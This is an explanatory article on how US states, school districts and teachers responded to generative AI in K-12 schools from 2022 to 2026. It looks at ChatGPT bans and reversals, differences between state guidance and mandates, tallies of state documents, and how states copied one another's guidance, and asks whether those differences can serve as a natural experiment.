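# State guidance on AI in US schools as a natural experiment

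## Who makes rules for US schools, and what would make their differences an experiment

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that writes essays, answers questions and produces computer code on request, in November 2022. Students were using it on assignments within months, according to Ballotpedia's *AI guidance issued by state departments of education*. No single authority in the United States was responsible for deciding what schools should do about such software, known as generative AI, so the decisions came from many places at different times. Some school districts banned it. State education departments began to publish advice in August 2023, and by the end of August 2026 those of 35 states and Puerto Rico had done so, according to *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026; K-12 means kindergarten to twelfth grade). Some legislatures, including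 Ohio's, have gone further and required every district to adopt an AI policy.

The same technology reached every state at about the same time, but the states responded on different dates, with different documents and different legal force. Comparing the states may show what a rule does. That depends on who has the power to make which rules, and on the conditions an experiment that nobody designed must meet before anyone can learn from it.

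### Washington, the state and the district

The federal government has less power over schools than state and local governments do. The U.S. Department of Education's *Federal Role in Education* calls education "primarily a State and local responsibility". In 2021 school districts got about 10 percent of their money from the federal government and about 45 percent each from state and local sources, according to the Hoover Institution's *Key Facts on Fiscal Federalism and Education*. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition against Federal control of education*, no federal education programme gives federal officials authority over a school's curriculum, teaching, staff or textbooks. The Department of Education therefore cannot use its programmes to make a high school allow or ban ChatGPT in English lessons. Congress has, however, restricted what schools may disclose about their students through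 the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, which matters to a teacher who wants to paste a student's file into a chatbot.

Two state bodies matter, and they have different powers. The legislature passes the laws that shape schooling. The Center for the Study of Federalism lists compulsory attendance, teacher certification, curriculum standards, graduation requirements and the operation of districts among the matters states decide. The state education agency, called something like the "department of education" in most states, oversees public schools under those laws. It can advise districts but often cannot command them. Ohio's legislature could order every district to adopt an AI policy. California's education department could not do this through its guidance, because the state's Education Code makes compliance with such guidance voluntary. Neither a legislature nor an agency can release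 a district from federal privacy law.

The federal department counts nearly 18,200 school districts below the state level. A district runs the public schools in its area, usually under an elected board. It hires teachers, sets their pay, buys supplies and makes most of the rules students follow during the day. Americans call this arrangement local control. One of the best-known accounts of it is in *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Texas's school funding system, partly because it left room for local control. The justices used the term to mean a community's freedom to spend more on its own children and its share in deciding how the schools spend the money. In a footnote, they listed what a Texas school board decided: whom to hire and dismiss, when to suspend a student, whether to offer kindergarten, where the attendance zones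 ran and, within general guidelines, how schools graded and promoted students.

Districts already had the power to act when ChatGPT appeared, because they control grading and discipline, where a program that writes essays causes trouble soonest. A school board can decide at its next meeting that a student who hands in a chatbot's essay gets a zero, but it cannot excuse its students from the state's graduation requirements, even if it thinks AI has made some of them obsolete.

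Justice White, who dissented in the Texas case, agreed that local control was valuable but argued that not every district really had it. Edgewood, a poor district, taxed its property at a higher rate than its rich neighbour Alamo Heights, yet raised only $26 per student above the local share that the state required, compared with about $330 in Alamo Heights. Something similar probably holds for AI rules. Every board in a state has the same legal freedom to write them, but boards that can pay for staff, lawyers and training are likely to do it sooner. Differences between early and late districts may therefore partly reflect differences in wealth.

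### Guidance, model policies and two sorts of law

In news reports, a state's "AI policy for schools" can refer to any of four instruments, which differ greatly in what they require of a district.

Guidance consists of published recommendations that no one is legally required to follow. The California Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) begins with a notice that the document is "in no way required to be followed". In the same notice, the department reminds districts that they must still follow federal and state privacy laws.

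A model policy is ready-made policy text that a district may adopt or adapt. Tony Thurmond, California's superintendent of public instruction, announced one in *Release of Model Policy* (2026). It covers, among other things, students' disclosure of AI use, limits on software that claims to detect AI writing, and parents' rights of review. As with guidance, compliance is voluntary, but a board with nobody to draft rules can adopt the finished text, which then becomes a rule for that district's schools.

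A legislature can also require the agency to write guidance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence* section of the state's School Code required the State Board of Education to publish guidance by 1 July 2026 on nine matters, from the basic concepts of machine learning to the needs of students with disabilities. Every duty in the section falls on the state board, so a district that does nothing about AI does not violate the law. The board announced its 409-page guidance on 9 July, and the reporter Peter Hancock, in *Illinois State Board of Education issues AI guidance* (2026), found no rules or mandates in it. California's department likewise wrote its model policy because a 2024 statute, Senate Bill 1288, required it to.

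Ohio has a mandate, which here means a law that requires the districts themselves to act. The *Artificial intelligence policy* section of the Ohio Revised Code required the state's education department to write a model policy by the end of 2025, and the department released one on 30 December. Each district then had to adopt "a policy on the use of artificial intelligence" by 1 July 2026, and may use the state's model. The requirement also covers specialist STEM schools and community schools (Ohio's name for charter schools, which receive public money but operate outside the districts).

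Ohio requires each district to have a policy but leaves the content to the board and sets no penalty for a district that adopts none. Reporters have confused this mandate with the state's model policy because the same short section covers both. Government Technology reported that a district could write its own policy as long as it aligned with the state's model, and Winona Hao of the National Association of State Boards of Education made the same claim in *States Take Next Steps on Governing AI Use in Schools*. The section contains no such condition. In practice, the mandate is much weaker than the word suggests, though it still requires more of districts than Illinois does.

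### How advice can work without force

Guidance may change what schools do even though nobody has to obey it. Lawyers use the term soft law for rules that have no legal force but still govern conduct in practice. Memon and colleagues describe one way this happens, in which organisations often comply before a rule binds them because they anticipate enforcement. Their precedent is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which are standards for making websites usable by disabled people. The guidelines were only recommendations for years, until the US Department of Justice adopted them as a requirement under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Public bodies that had already followed them then had less to change.

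State guidance can also influence districts in more ordinary ways. A superintendent who has to answer an angry parent can point to the state's document, and a board without its own expertise may take the agency's recommendation as the safe choice. Soft law may have had some effect on what boards wrote, but it affects classrooms only if it reaches teachers, and often it does not. Memon and colleagues cite 2026 surveys of educators by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation in which 59 percent used AI for school work and only 18 percent had received any formal guidance from their administrators.

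Anticipation also makes a mandate's effects harder to measure. If districts act when they expect a law, before it takes effect, its effective date is the wrong date to measure from.

### What a natural experiment needs

In a natural experiment, events outside the researcher's control determine who receives a treatment, whereas in an ordinary experiment the researcher assigns it, usually at random. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (2025), a framework for public health research, defines natural experiments broadly as events or processes that split a population into exposed and unexposed groups, or into groups with different degrees of exposure. The idea of degrees of exposure fits American schools, where a district may be subject to a mandate, to advice alone or to neither.

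Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, discusses a similar case. In 1996 Copenhagen divided its territory into fifteen districts and gave four of them a local administration for four years. In 2000 the whole city voted on whether to extend or end the arrangement. Lassen, a researcher, then compared turnout in the four districts with turnout in the others. He reasoned that people who had lived under local administration knew more about it, and that better-informed people are more likely to vote. City officials had picked the four districts because together they resembled the city as a whole, rather than by lottery.

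A comparison of American states needs the same four things the study depended on. One is a change with a known date. Copenhagen's began in 1996, and Ohio's districts had until 1 July 2026. The date lets a researcher check whether the places were already diverging before the change. Titiunik counts this clear separation of before and after among the main advantages of natural experiments over other studies without random assignment.

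There must also be comparable places without the change. Nobody can observe Ohio in 2027 both with and without its mandate, so researchers have to compare it with a state that has none. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two states are otherwise similar. If legislatures tend to act where schools are already keen on AI, schools in those states will look different afterwards regardless of the law's effect. Craig and colleagues (2017), in an overview also titled *Natural Experiments*, call this selective exposure. Staggered adoption, in which states start at different times, helps a little because a late state can serve as the comparison for an early one until its own rule takes effect.

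There must also be no spillover, which happens when one place's policy affects another place. If a district in Michigan copies Ohio's model policy, Michigan no longer represents schools without that policy, and a comparison of the two states will understate the policy's effect.

The last requirement is an outcome measured in the same way in both places, before and after. This was easy in Copenhagen because cities count votes. For AI in schools, the outcome might be the share of districts with a written policy, of teachers with training, or of students who can state the rule on their own homework. A mandate could raise the share of districts with a policy to 100 percent without changing the other two.

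Even with all four, Titiunik warns against thinking of a natural experiment as a slightly imperfect version of a randomised one. In a randomised experiment, the researcher knows each participant's chance of receiving the treatment because the researcher set it. In a natural experiment nobody knows those chances, which she considers a difference in kind rather than degree. Her definition also requires that the treatment depend on some external factor, and the state AI laws fit this requirement awkwardly. Ohio's mandate was external to any single district but not to the state as a whole, since the state legislature chose it, perhaps for reasons that also affect how Ohio's schools use AI.

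The hope that states will learn from one another's differences is much older than AI. In 1932, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". He was dissenting in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make or sell ice. The Court applied his laboratory comparison to schools in the Texas case of 1973, and Memon and colleagues apply it to the states' AI guidance.

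Brandeis was defending a state's freedom to try something, but learning from the trial is a separate matter. For AI in schools, that depends on whether teachers and districts had their own ways of handling AI before the states published anything, whether those practices shaped what the states wrote, and whether the states' rules then changed what happened in schools. The answers depend on each other. If a state mostly writes down what its districts already do, a later survey will find that the districts' practices match the rule, even though the rule didn't cause them.

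## Late 2022 to autumn 2023: districts and teachers act before any state does

School districts began blocking ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release. A district can block a site without writing a rule, by setting its web filter so that the page won't open on school networks or district-owned devices. In Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*, a January 2023 round-up of large districts' positions, a spokesperson for Baltimore County in Maryland said the district had not "created or changed policy" but had blocked the site on student devices.

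Los Angeles Unified, the country's second-largest district, blocked ChatGPT in December to "protect academic honesty, while a risk/benefit assessment is conducted". Seattle also blocked it that month. A spokesman told the technology news site GeekWire that Seattle "requires original thought and work from students" and blocks other "cheating tools". According to *Should schools ban or integrate generative AI in the classroom?* (Ta and West, 2023), these include the AI writing services Rytr and Jasper.

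New York City, the largest district, confirmed on 3 January 2023 that it had blocked ChatGPT. In Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*, the spokesperson Jenna Lyle cited harm to students' learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the program's output, and said that quick answers do not build critical thinking. Schools could still request access to study the technology. Los Angeles and Seattle had blocked ChatGPT a few weeks earlier, although Ta and West call New York the first school system to do so.

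Other districts followed quickly. BestColleges' *These Schools and Colleges Have Banned Chat GPT and Similar AI Tools* (2023) listed 18 districts in 12 states by 27 March. Many of its dates are no more precise than "early 2023", and it omits Austin, Texas, and Walla Walla, Washington, which had also blocked ChatGPT. Districts gave different reasons for blocking it. Fairfax County in Virginia cited the Children's Internet Protection Act, a federal law on filtering what children can see online, and Austin cited child safety and academic integrity.

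Many large districts did not block ChatGPT. Philadelphia left it open, as did Chicago while it reviewed the risks. Jefferson County, Kentucky, said nobody had raised a concern, and a spokesperson for Cobb County, Georgia, said a good teacher could make it "a valuable tool". Districts in the same state also disagreed. In Maryland, Baltimore County and Montgomery County blocked the program, while neighbouring Prince George's County kept it available under review. Anyone who later compares Maryland with another state will therefore be comparing two mixtures of district policies that began to form before either state had published AI guidance.

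The blocks probably did little to stop students, who could open ChatGPT on a phone or at home. Karli Hart, an English teacher at Walla Walla High School, caught students using it during the ban, according to the Whitman Wire, a local college newspaper. Adam Stevens, a history teacher in Brooklyn, told Chalkbeat that people had raised the same fears about Google, and that schools could better discourage cheating by assigning work worth doing.

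### Two districts change their minds

New York City reversed course four and a half months after its block. The chancellor, David Banks, announced the change in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, a Chalkbeat essay timed for an international "Day of AI" on 18 May 2023. He attributed the original restriction to possible misuse and educators' concerns. He defended the initial caution, but wrote that the "knee-jerk fear and risk overlooked the potential of generative AI". He also pointed out that the city had never banned ChatGPT outright. It had put the program on the same restricted list as YouTube and Netflix, and schools could request access.

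Between January and May the department had talked to technology companies and consulted its own teachers, and it found that many of those teachers were already using generative AI. At one middle school in Queens, students asked ChatGPT questions and checked its answers, while their teachers tried it for lesson plans and grading. Banks had an interest in describing his reversal as considered, but by his account the central office learned from classrooms that had gone ahead without it. He promised teachers a toolkit, examples and a place to share what they found, but no rule on what students could hand in.

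Walla Walla, a district of about 5,500 students, went through the same change on a smaller scale. Singer (2023) reports in *How Teachers and Students Think about and Use A.I* that administrators blocked student access in February and lifted the block in July. In the meantime, about 16 teachers sat on a committee to learn the software and draft procedures for its use. "We blocked it so we could get out ahead of it," the district's technology director, Keith Ross, said in Government Technology's *Walla Walla Schools to Repeal Ban on ChatGPT and Embrace It*. He added that most districts were doing the same and did not plan to keep their blocks for long. In August, Singer, a New York Times reporter, sat in on a ChatGPT workshop for the high school's teachers.

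By October, attitudes had changed well beyond these two places. Keith Krueger, who heads the Consortium for School Networking, an association of school technology officials, told Education Week (2023) that it was a "different moment" from the winter's "rush to ban AI". When he asked an audience who was considering an AI policy, nearly everyone raised a hand.

### Two districts with documents of their own

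Gwinnett County, a district of about 177,000 students outside Atlanta, has the earliest claim to an AI framework. According to EdSurge's *A District, a Diagnostic and a Drive for AI Readiness* (2025), an Intel-sponsored article, the district and its partners created one in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The framework covers six areas of learning: data science, mathematical reasoning, creative problem solving, ethics, applied experiences and programming. The district was planning a new school, Seckinger High School, around AI. Work Shift, a news site about education and jobs, describes lessons in which first-graders instruct a small robot to plot points on a line graph and art students write an algorithm to reproduce their own designs.

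The claim needs two qualifications. First, Gwinnett's framework is a plan for teaching students about AI, and it would not have helped a teacher in January 2023 decide what to do about an essay written by a chatbot. The school board's technology policy did not mention AI until Gwinnett County Public Schools' *Responsible Use of Technology and Electronic Media* (2024), which took effect on 15 August 2024 and commits the district to "safe, responsible, and ethical use of AI" without much detail. Second, Georgia's State Board of Education had already adopted standards for three high-school AI courses on 13 May 2021, according to PAGE's *May State Board of Education Meeting* (2021), a newsletter from a Georgia teachers' association. The state wrote its AI standards together with Gwinnett, several universities and companies such as Microsoft and Google, and the district's curriculum now builds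 on those standards.

Peninsula School District in Washington state is a better example of a district that moved first on generative AI. According to its AI page, the district released a statement of principles on 15 July 2023, about a month before any state published guidance. It compared AI to a GPS, which gives directions while the driver stays in control. It wrote that AI should take over routine tasks so that teachers have more time with students, and that teachers may override what a tool recommends. It also said that staff must protect student data, and warned that programs claiming to detect AI writing were too unreliable to settle decisions about a student.

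Unlike the winter's blocks, the attached sample classroom policy encouraged students to use ChatGPT and similar tools, and it made their use mandatory for some projects. Students had to add a short note to their work explaining how and why they had used AI and listing their prompts. They remained responsible for any factual errors the AI made.

Klein (2024), in *Need an AI Policy for Your Schools?*, interviewed Kris Hagel, the official who wrote the statement. He said teachers who were already using AI with students had asked for it so that they would "have cover if a parent complains". Hagel highlighted the parts he thought important in a May 2023 U.S. Department of Education report on AI in teaching, pasted them into ChatGPT with a couple of other documents and asked for a rough draft. He then had ChatGPT rewrite the draft in his own style, using four samples of his writing. District staff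 and the teachers working with AI commented on it before the district released it. He advised other districts to try the technology, find out what works and then write the rules, which is the reverse of how schools usually adopt things.

Some districts borrowed Peninsula's text, which Hagel encouraged. The state's association of school principals, AWSP (2023), was recommending it to members by 15 September. Elsewhere in Washington, Central Valley School District's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guiding Principals & Beliefs* cites Peninsula's page, which its staff consulted that December. Ferndale School District's *AI Beliefs* repeats whole phrases from Peninsula's page, next to a passage aligning the district with the state education agency's 2024 guidance. A researcher who looked only at the finished Ferndale page could easily credit the state with wording that came from Peninsula.

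### What the state agencies were doing

In May and June 2023, the State Educational Technology Directors Association surveyed 104 officials from 45 states, Guam and the Defense Department's schools. *Schools Want Guidance on AI Use in Classrooms* (Klein, 2023) reported that 55 percent of them saw growing interest in guidance or policy on classroom AI, but only 2 percent, about two people, said their state was working to provide any. The 2 percent is a share of officials, not states, and officials from the same state could have given different answers.

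In August 2023 the Center on Reinventing Public Education (CRPE), a research centre at Arizona State University, looked for official state guidance on AI and found none. It then wrote to the education departments of all fifty states and the District of Columbia to ask about their plans, and published the answers on 31 October in *AI Is Already Disrupting Education, but Only 13 States Are Offering Guidance*.

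| Position in autumn 2023 | Departments |
|---|---|
| Had published guidance (California and Oregon) | 2 |
| Were writing guidance | 11 |
| Had no plans to offer any | 21 |
| Did not reply, and had no guidance publicly available | 17 |

Oregon's guidance came first, in August, followed by California's. Axios' *How California schools can bring AI into classrooms* names the eleven departments that were writing theirs, including Washington's and Ohio's. The line between "writing" and "no plans" was not sharp. For example, CRPE describes North Carolina's department as still developing guidance, but Axios does not list it among the eleven.

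Departments with no plans gave different reasons. Iowa and Wyoming, which have a strong tradition of local control, deferred to their districts. Colorado was waiting for a new law or a direction from its state board. Kansas had not discussed the matter. North Dakota also deferred to its districts, although its superintendent, Kirsten Baesler, had challenged everyone in her agency to learn and use ChatGPT.

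Districts moved first, but many local leaders would have preferred more direction from their states. School and district administrators told CRPE in focus groups that they wanted more state guidance on using generative AI responsibly. Hagel had met superintendents who wanted state standards before they did anything, and he thought they risked letting a whole class of 12th-graders leave school without learning anything about AI.

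### Schools in the autumn of 2023

The best national data on this period come from two surveys by RAND, a non-profit research organisation, reported in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024). RAND surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,020 public school teachers between 11 October and 7 November 2023, and a similar sample of 231 districts between 12 October and 14 December. It also interviewed 11 district leaders that winter. Oregon and California had published guidance by the time of the surveys, but in most of the country teachers and districts had none from their state.

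Eighteen percent of teachers used AI in their teaching. Another 15 percent had tried it but did not intend to use it regularly, and 66 percent did not use it for teaching at all. English and social studies teachers were the most likely to use it, at 27 percent. The 18 percent figure overstates how far ChatGPT had spread, because the researchers also counted tools such as Khan Academy's adaptive exercises and Amazon's Alexa as AI. Among the teachers who used AI, 80 percent used platforms such as Google Classroom every week and 53 percent used chatbots every week, so about one teacher in ten was using a chatbot weekly.

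More teachers used AI because someone had provided or recommended it (11 percent of all teachers) than because they had sought it out themselves (8 percent). Banks met some teachers in New York who had experimented with chatbots before anyone in charge noticed, but a year after ChatGPT's release such teachers were a small minority.

Districts had done more about training than about rules. Twenty-three percent had already trained teachers on generative AI, and another 37 percent planned to do so before the school year ended. Only 5 percent had adopted a policy on students' use of it. Another 31 percent were working on one, 17 percent thought their existing rules on acceptable technology use covered it, and 47 percent had no policy and no plans for one. Similarly, 90 percent of teachers said their district had no policy on students' use of AI.

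Diliberti and colleagues also found early signs of a gap between better-off and poorer districts, as would be expected if capacity decides which districts act first. Twenty-seven percent of districts where most students were white had trained their teachers, compared with 11 percent of those where most were students of colour.

All eleven leaders complained about the lack of guidance on policy and training, and relied on personal contacts because they had not yet received help from their state departments. Six were writing AI policies, and none of them intended a ban. One doubted that a policy could keep up with "something that is sort of eternally redefining itself". However, the eleven had volunteered and none ran a large district, so their openness to AI is weak evidence about the big urban systems that had blocked ChatGPT the winter before.

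These figures are a useful baseline but don't describe schools today, because AI use has since become nearly universal. The researchers Campos and Singleton have charted that rise as an adoption curve.

### What came first, and whether it was adaptation

Local action on generative AI came before state action almost everywhere that anyone acted. Districts were blocking ChatGPT about eight months before Oregon published its guidance, and New York City had reversed its block three months before. When Washington's state education agency, OSPI, announced its guidance in 2024, it acknowledged that schools across the state were "already pioneering efforts" to bring AI into lessons.

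Districts did not always act without outside guidance, however. Peninsula's statement, the best known from a district, drew on the federal report of May 2023, so a government document did come first, though it was federal rather than state. Many other districts had no policy and no plans for one. Where state guidance reached them, it came before any local rule and could only have followed what individual teachers and students were already doing.

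Much of this falls short of adaptation, which means changing how a school works because a technology exists, for instance by setting different homework or grading it differently. Blocks are attempts to avoid such changes, at least for a while. In Walla Walla the pause led to adaptation, because a committee used the time to work out new procedures. The results in Los Angeles are harder to judge. The district later let students aged 13 and over use AI under supervision, but in September 2026 it blocked generative AI on student devices again while a new committee works on a policy, as Dale reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*.

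Having no policy on AI is not a form of adaptation, though it can be a choice. A district that thought its existing rules already covered chatbots had at least considered the question. One with no policy and no plans for one may have decided to leave the question to teachers, or may never have discussed it. RAND's numbers don't distinguish between these two possibilities.

The word "adaptation" fits some individual teachers best. Jennifer Parnell, who teaches at a private school in New Jersey and so answers to no district, began trying chatbots in December 2022. For a final exam in US history, she had ChatGPT write an essay, and her students had to find its errors and rewrite it. This was adaptation in the full sense because it changed what she was testing. Public school teachers were surely giving similar exams, but each could change only her own, and in 2023 most districts had not yet decided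 whether other teachers' exams should change.

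## August 2023 onwards: how the state documents were written and copied

Oregon's education department published the first state guidance on AI in schools in August 2023, and California's followed in September. West Virginia, North Carolina and Washington published theirs in January 2024. Klein (2024), in *Districts Are Hungry for AI Guidance. Here’s How One State Crafted It*, reported on 11 January that West Virginia was the third state to do so. North Carolina was the fourth and Washington the fifth, according to *Superintendent Reykdal Introduces Guidance for Integration of Human-Centered AI*, a press release from Washington's education agency, OSPI.

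Most other states took longer. Playlab, an organisation that helps teachers build AI tools, keeps a directory called *AI State Policies*. Playlab's September 2026 version dates the first documents from Utah, Alabama and Louisiana to April, June and August 2024. Georgia, New Mexico, Massachusetts, Rhode Island, Alaska and Montana published during 2025. Vermont published in January 2026, Illinois in July and Idaho in August.

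SETDA, the association of state school-technology officials that ran the 2023 survey, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity Top List of State Education Technology Priorities* (2024) that 92 percent of respondents saw more interest in AI guidance, up from 54 percent a year earlier. About half of respondents said their state had prepared guidance over the past year. In the 2025 survey, only 40 percent said their state had issued any, according to Education Week, although states had not withdrawn their documents in large numbers in between. As in 2023, these are shares of officials, who may not be the same from year to year, so the surveys are a poor way to count states.

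### Why the tallies differ

Lists of documents should be more reliable, but the published counts also change oddly. The number of states counted rose from 34 at the end of 2025 to 37 in June 2026, fell to 35 in August and rose to 40 in September.

| Who counted | As of | States | What the compilers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballotpedia | August 2025 | 27 | Guidance from state education departments |
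| NASBE | End of 2025 | 34 | The states on a list by the organisation AI for Education, dated October 2025 |
| Playlab | June 2026 | 37 and Puerto Rico | Official guidance or policy frameworks |
| Memon and colleagues | 31 August 2026 | 35 and Puerto Rico | Guidance from state education departments, starting from Ballotpedia's list |
| Playlab | September 2026 | 40 and Puerto Rico | Official guidance or policy frameworks |

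Playlab lists 40 states, made up of the 35 that Memon and colleagues list plus Arizona, Tennessee, Florida, Idaho and Vermont. Memon and colleagues left out Arizona because an institute at Northern Arizona University publishes the guidance there. Tennessee's agency has issued no guidance, but Playlab lists the state because its school boards association wrote a model policy. Most districts adopt it verbatim to satisfy a state law requiring them to have a policy. Florida's entry is a binding rule that the State Board of Education adopted on 16 September 2026, after Memon and colleagues had closed their list.

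Idaho and Vermont are harder to explain. Idaho's State Board approved a framework in mid-August, perhaps too late to be included on Ballotpedia's page. Vermont's Agency of Education published its guidance in January, and it seems to meet the definition that Memon and colleagues used. They checked the states without documents against a 2025 index, which could not have included Vermont's guidance, and also searched by hand. By their definition, 36 or 37 states probably had guidance at the end of August.

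The definition is also hard to apply consistently. Memon and colleagues include Connecticut, although the state's Commission for Educational Technology wrote that document. They include Colorado but exclude Arizona, although in both states an outside partner led the writing and the education department advised on the text and endorsed it. A tally also doesn't distinguish between kinds of document. Hawaii's guidance is two pages long, New Jersey's is a three-page set of definitions and links, and Illinois's runs to more than 400 pages.

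The lists disagree on dates as much as on totals. Oregon first published its guidance in August 2023, but Playlab dates it to 2024, and Memon and colleagues record the latest version, from June 2026. North Carolina's department issued 20 updates in the two years after its first release. Memon and colleagues found no version history in 72 percent of the documents, and sometimes could not tell when a state had first published. A researcher comparing schools before and after guidance would have to establish the first date state by state, because the lists do not reliably include it.

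### Why some agencies moved early and others waited

The first agencies to publish guidance seem to have done so without orders from their legislatures. California's statute on AI guidance dates from 2024, a year after the state's first document, and Playlab dates the laws behind the Illinois and Idaho guidance to 2025 and 2026. By September 2026 at least 13 states had passed laws about AI in education, according to *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* (Altavena, 2026). These laws most often told agencies and districts to write their own guidance. In 2023 and early 2024, most agencies were probably free to choose whether to publish, which raises the question of why only some did.

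Erika Klose, West Virginia's director of academic support, told Klein that the state wrote its guidance because updating it when a problem arose would be more efficient than starting to write it then. Officials also limited the work by explaining how existing rules on cheating and student data applied to AI. Klose called the result "Version 1.0".

The best evidence on the reasons of a larger group of states is in two studies by CRPE, the research centre that in 2023 had found only two states with guidance. The earlier study, *States and AI* (Harrison and Dusseault, 2026), is a database of what 20 "early adopter" states had done. The researchers picked states that experts had recommended or that had visibly acted on AI, with some attention to geographic and political variety, and collected public information on them between November 2025 and January 2026. Sixteen of the 20 had issued guidance,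 all of it non-binding. Eighteen offered training for teachers, and 11 ran pilots of AI tools or strategies.

*Leading Through Uncertainty* (Harrison, Pangelinan and Dusseault, 2026), the later study, adds the agencies' own accounts. In November 2025 the researchers surveyed leaders in 55 states and territories and received 29 responses from 28 of them. Between December and April they interviewed staff from 14 state agencies and leaders from nine outside organisations that work with the agencies. The researchers warn that the people who answered were already engaged with AI, so the findings may overstate how much the states were doing.

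Some of these agencies published quickly so that districts would have something to discuss. One official conceded that the early guidance was "very high level" and "very generic", but said that districts appreciated having it and that the agency later asked what else they needed. Other agencies held off. One leader described "a deliberate wait" to give schools time to work out what they needed before the agency started "creating PDFs". A common fear was that guidance would go out of date. One participant gave this as the reason for keeping the state's advice general: "In six months, everything that I’m saying now could be obsolete."

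It is difficult to know how deliberate the waiting was. The interviews took place more than three years after ChatGPT's release, and leaders whose agency had no one to write guidance in 2023 could sincerely remember the gap as a choice. Many leaders also told Harrison and colleagues that they lacked the authority to order districts to do anything and the capacity to enforce such an order. This explains why states published advice, but not why some published it late, since an agency needs no special authority to give it. The same leaders also worried about overstepping in states where districts expect to be left alone, which may have slowed a few of them.

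Staffing better explains the timing. Few agencies have anyone dedicated to AI. The work usually goes to people who already run digital learning or computer science, and one leader's only AI consultant was funded by a budget line that might not be renewed. Agencies made up for the lack of staff by working with partners. Twenty-one of the 29 respondents reported working with universities on AI or planning to. In Colorado, the nonprofit Colorado Education Initiative led the writing of the state's document.

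Where the state agency published nothing, partners sometimes helped schools directly. In Texas, a community foundation's initiative has run a programme on AI for district leaders since 2025. Idaho's department offered AI workshops with a state science and technology centre before it had any guidance. A study that used such states as the untreated comparison group would therefore compare guidance with other kinds of help.

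Politics seems to matter less than one might expect. Harrison and Dusseault sorted their 20 states by party and concluded that Republican and Democratic states were acting at similar rates, except on pilots.

| What the state had done | Democratic-leaning (7) | Republican-leaning (8) | Divided (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued guidance | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Supported training for teachers | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Offered pilots | 1 | 6 | 4 |
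| Worked with partners | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The numbers are too small to support much more than that. Two more Republican-leaning states in the guidance row would erase the difference between the parties. A larger weakness is that the database includes only states that had done something about AI, so the table cannot show whether party affects the decision to act. Playlab's list of 40 states gives some evidence on this. The states missing from it are Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New York, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, South Dakota and Texas. Republicans control the government in most of them, which hints at a difference, though with only ten states this could be chance. The absence of guidance may also mean little. In Arkansas, a 2025 law requires school districts and other public bodies to have policies on authorised uses of AI, according to the Education Commission of the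 States' *State Artificial Intelligence AI Guidelines* (2026).

In autumn 2023, Iowa, Wyoming, Colorado, Kansas and North Dakota were among the states that had no plans for guidance. Wyoming, Colorado and North Dakota have since published some, but Iowa and Kansas have not. A tradition of local control did not determine which states published, since Wyoming, like Iowa, had been deferring to its districts. Wyoming's eventual document contains a good deal of other people's text.

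### Whom the states cite

Memon and colleagues traced where the states' material came from. They searched the latest version of each of the 36 documents (35 states and Puerto Rico, 1,539 pages) for links, known organisations and laws, and the names of other states. They then removed links to a state's own website, mentions of products such as ChatGPT, and other matches that did not point to an outside source. They counted each source once per state so that the longest documents would not dominate the results.

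The states cite 328 distinct sources, with a median of 19 per state. The most common is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, the federal student privacy law, which 29 of the 36 states cite. TeachAI and the U.S. Department of Education follow, with 28 states each. Two-thirds of the sources (219) are cited by only one state. On average, two states share about one in eight of the sources that either cites, and neighbouring states share no more than distant ones.

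TeachAI is an initiative that a group of nonprofits launched in 2023 to help schools with AI policy. Its main product is a toolkit with sample guidance that schools and governments can adapt. Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science in schools, helped launch TeachAI, and the two wrote the toolkit with Digital Promise, another education nonprofit. Sixteen states cite Code.org and sixteen cite Digital Promise, but these two and TeachAI are closer to one group of organisations than to three separate authorities.

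But a citation is weak evidence of influence. Memon and colleagues counted a state as citing TeachAI even if its document only linked to the toolkit in a list of resources. The many citations of the federal privacy law are even weaker evidence, because schools in every state have to comply with it, so any careful official would mention it without having seen another state's document.

Shared wording is better evidence. Wyoming's department used TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia's and Utah's adapted it. Memon and colleagues searched systematically for runs of ten consecutive words that appeared in more than one document, and found 6,239. Because the runs overlap, a copied sentence of thirty words contains 21 of them, and a single unbroken passage of about 6,250 words would account for the whole total. They also found 88 nearly identical sentences. Neither count shows the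 direction of copying, and two states with the same paragraph may both have taken it from TeachAI without reading each other's guidance.

### What states took from one another

Twenty-one of the 36 state documents cite at least one other state, and Memon and colleagues counted 61 such citations. One of them read the passage around each candidate citation to decide how the citing state had used the other's work. In 53 cases it had only pointed to that work, in a footnote or a list of resources. In the other eight, which the study calls explicit adoptions, the state took something specific, such as a model or a piece of text, and acknowledged the source. Many of the 61 citations are to Oregon, North Carolina and Washington. Earlier documents tend to be cited more, but only four states cite California, which published second.

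Washington was the source in at least four of the eight adoptions. North Carolina and Ohio build on an idea that Washington's education agency, OSPI, calls "Human AI Human". OSPI's *Human-Centered AI Guidance for K-12 Public Schools* (2024) explains that any use of AI in school should start with a person's question and end with a person's reflection on the result. The two states also adopted Washington's five-step scale for student use of AI, which runs from no AI to AI as a co-creator. Wisconsin acknowledges material "borrowed from" Washington, and Wyoming also adapted some.

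Shahan Ali Memon, the study's first author, sat on the advisory group for Washington's guidance and helped write it, as the paper discloses. His role probably did not affect the counts of links and names, which came from a program and a fixed list of sources. It could matter more for the adoptions, because one person identified those by reading. On a second reading, that person changed two citations of Washington's material from references to adoptions. But the borrowing states had themselves written "borrowed from" and "As adapted from", so those two citations would be hard to code any other way.

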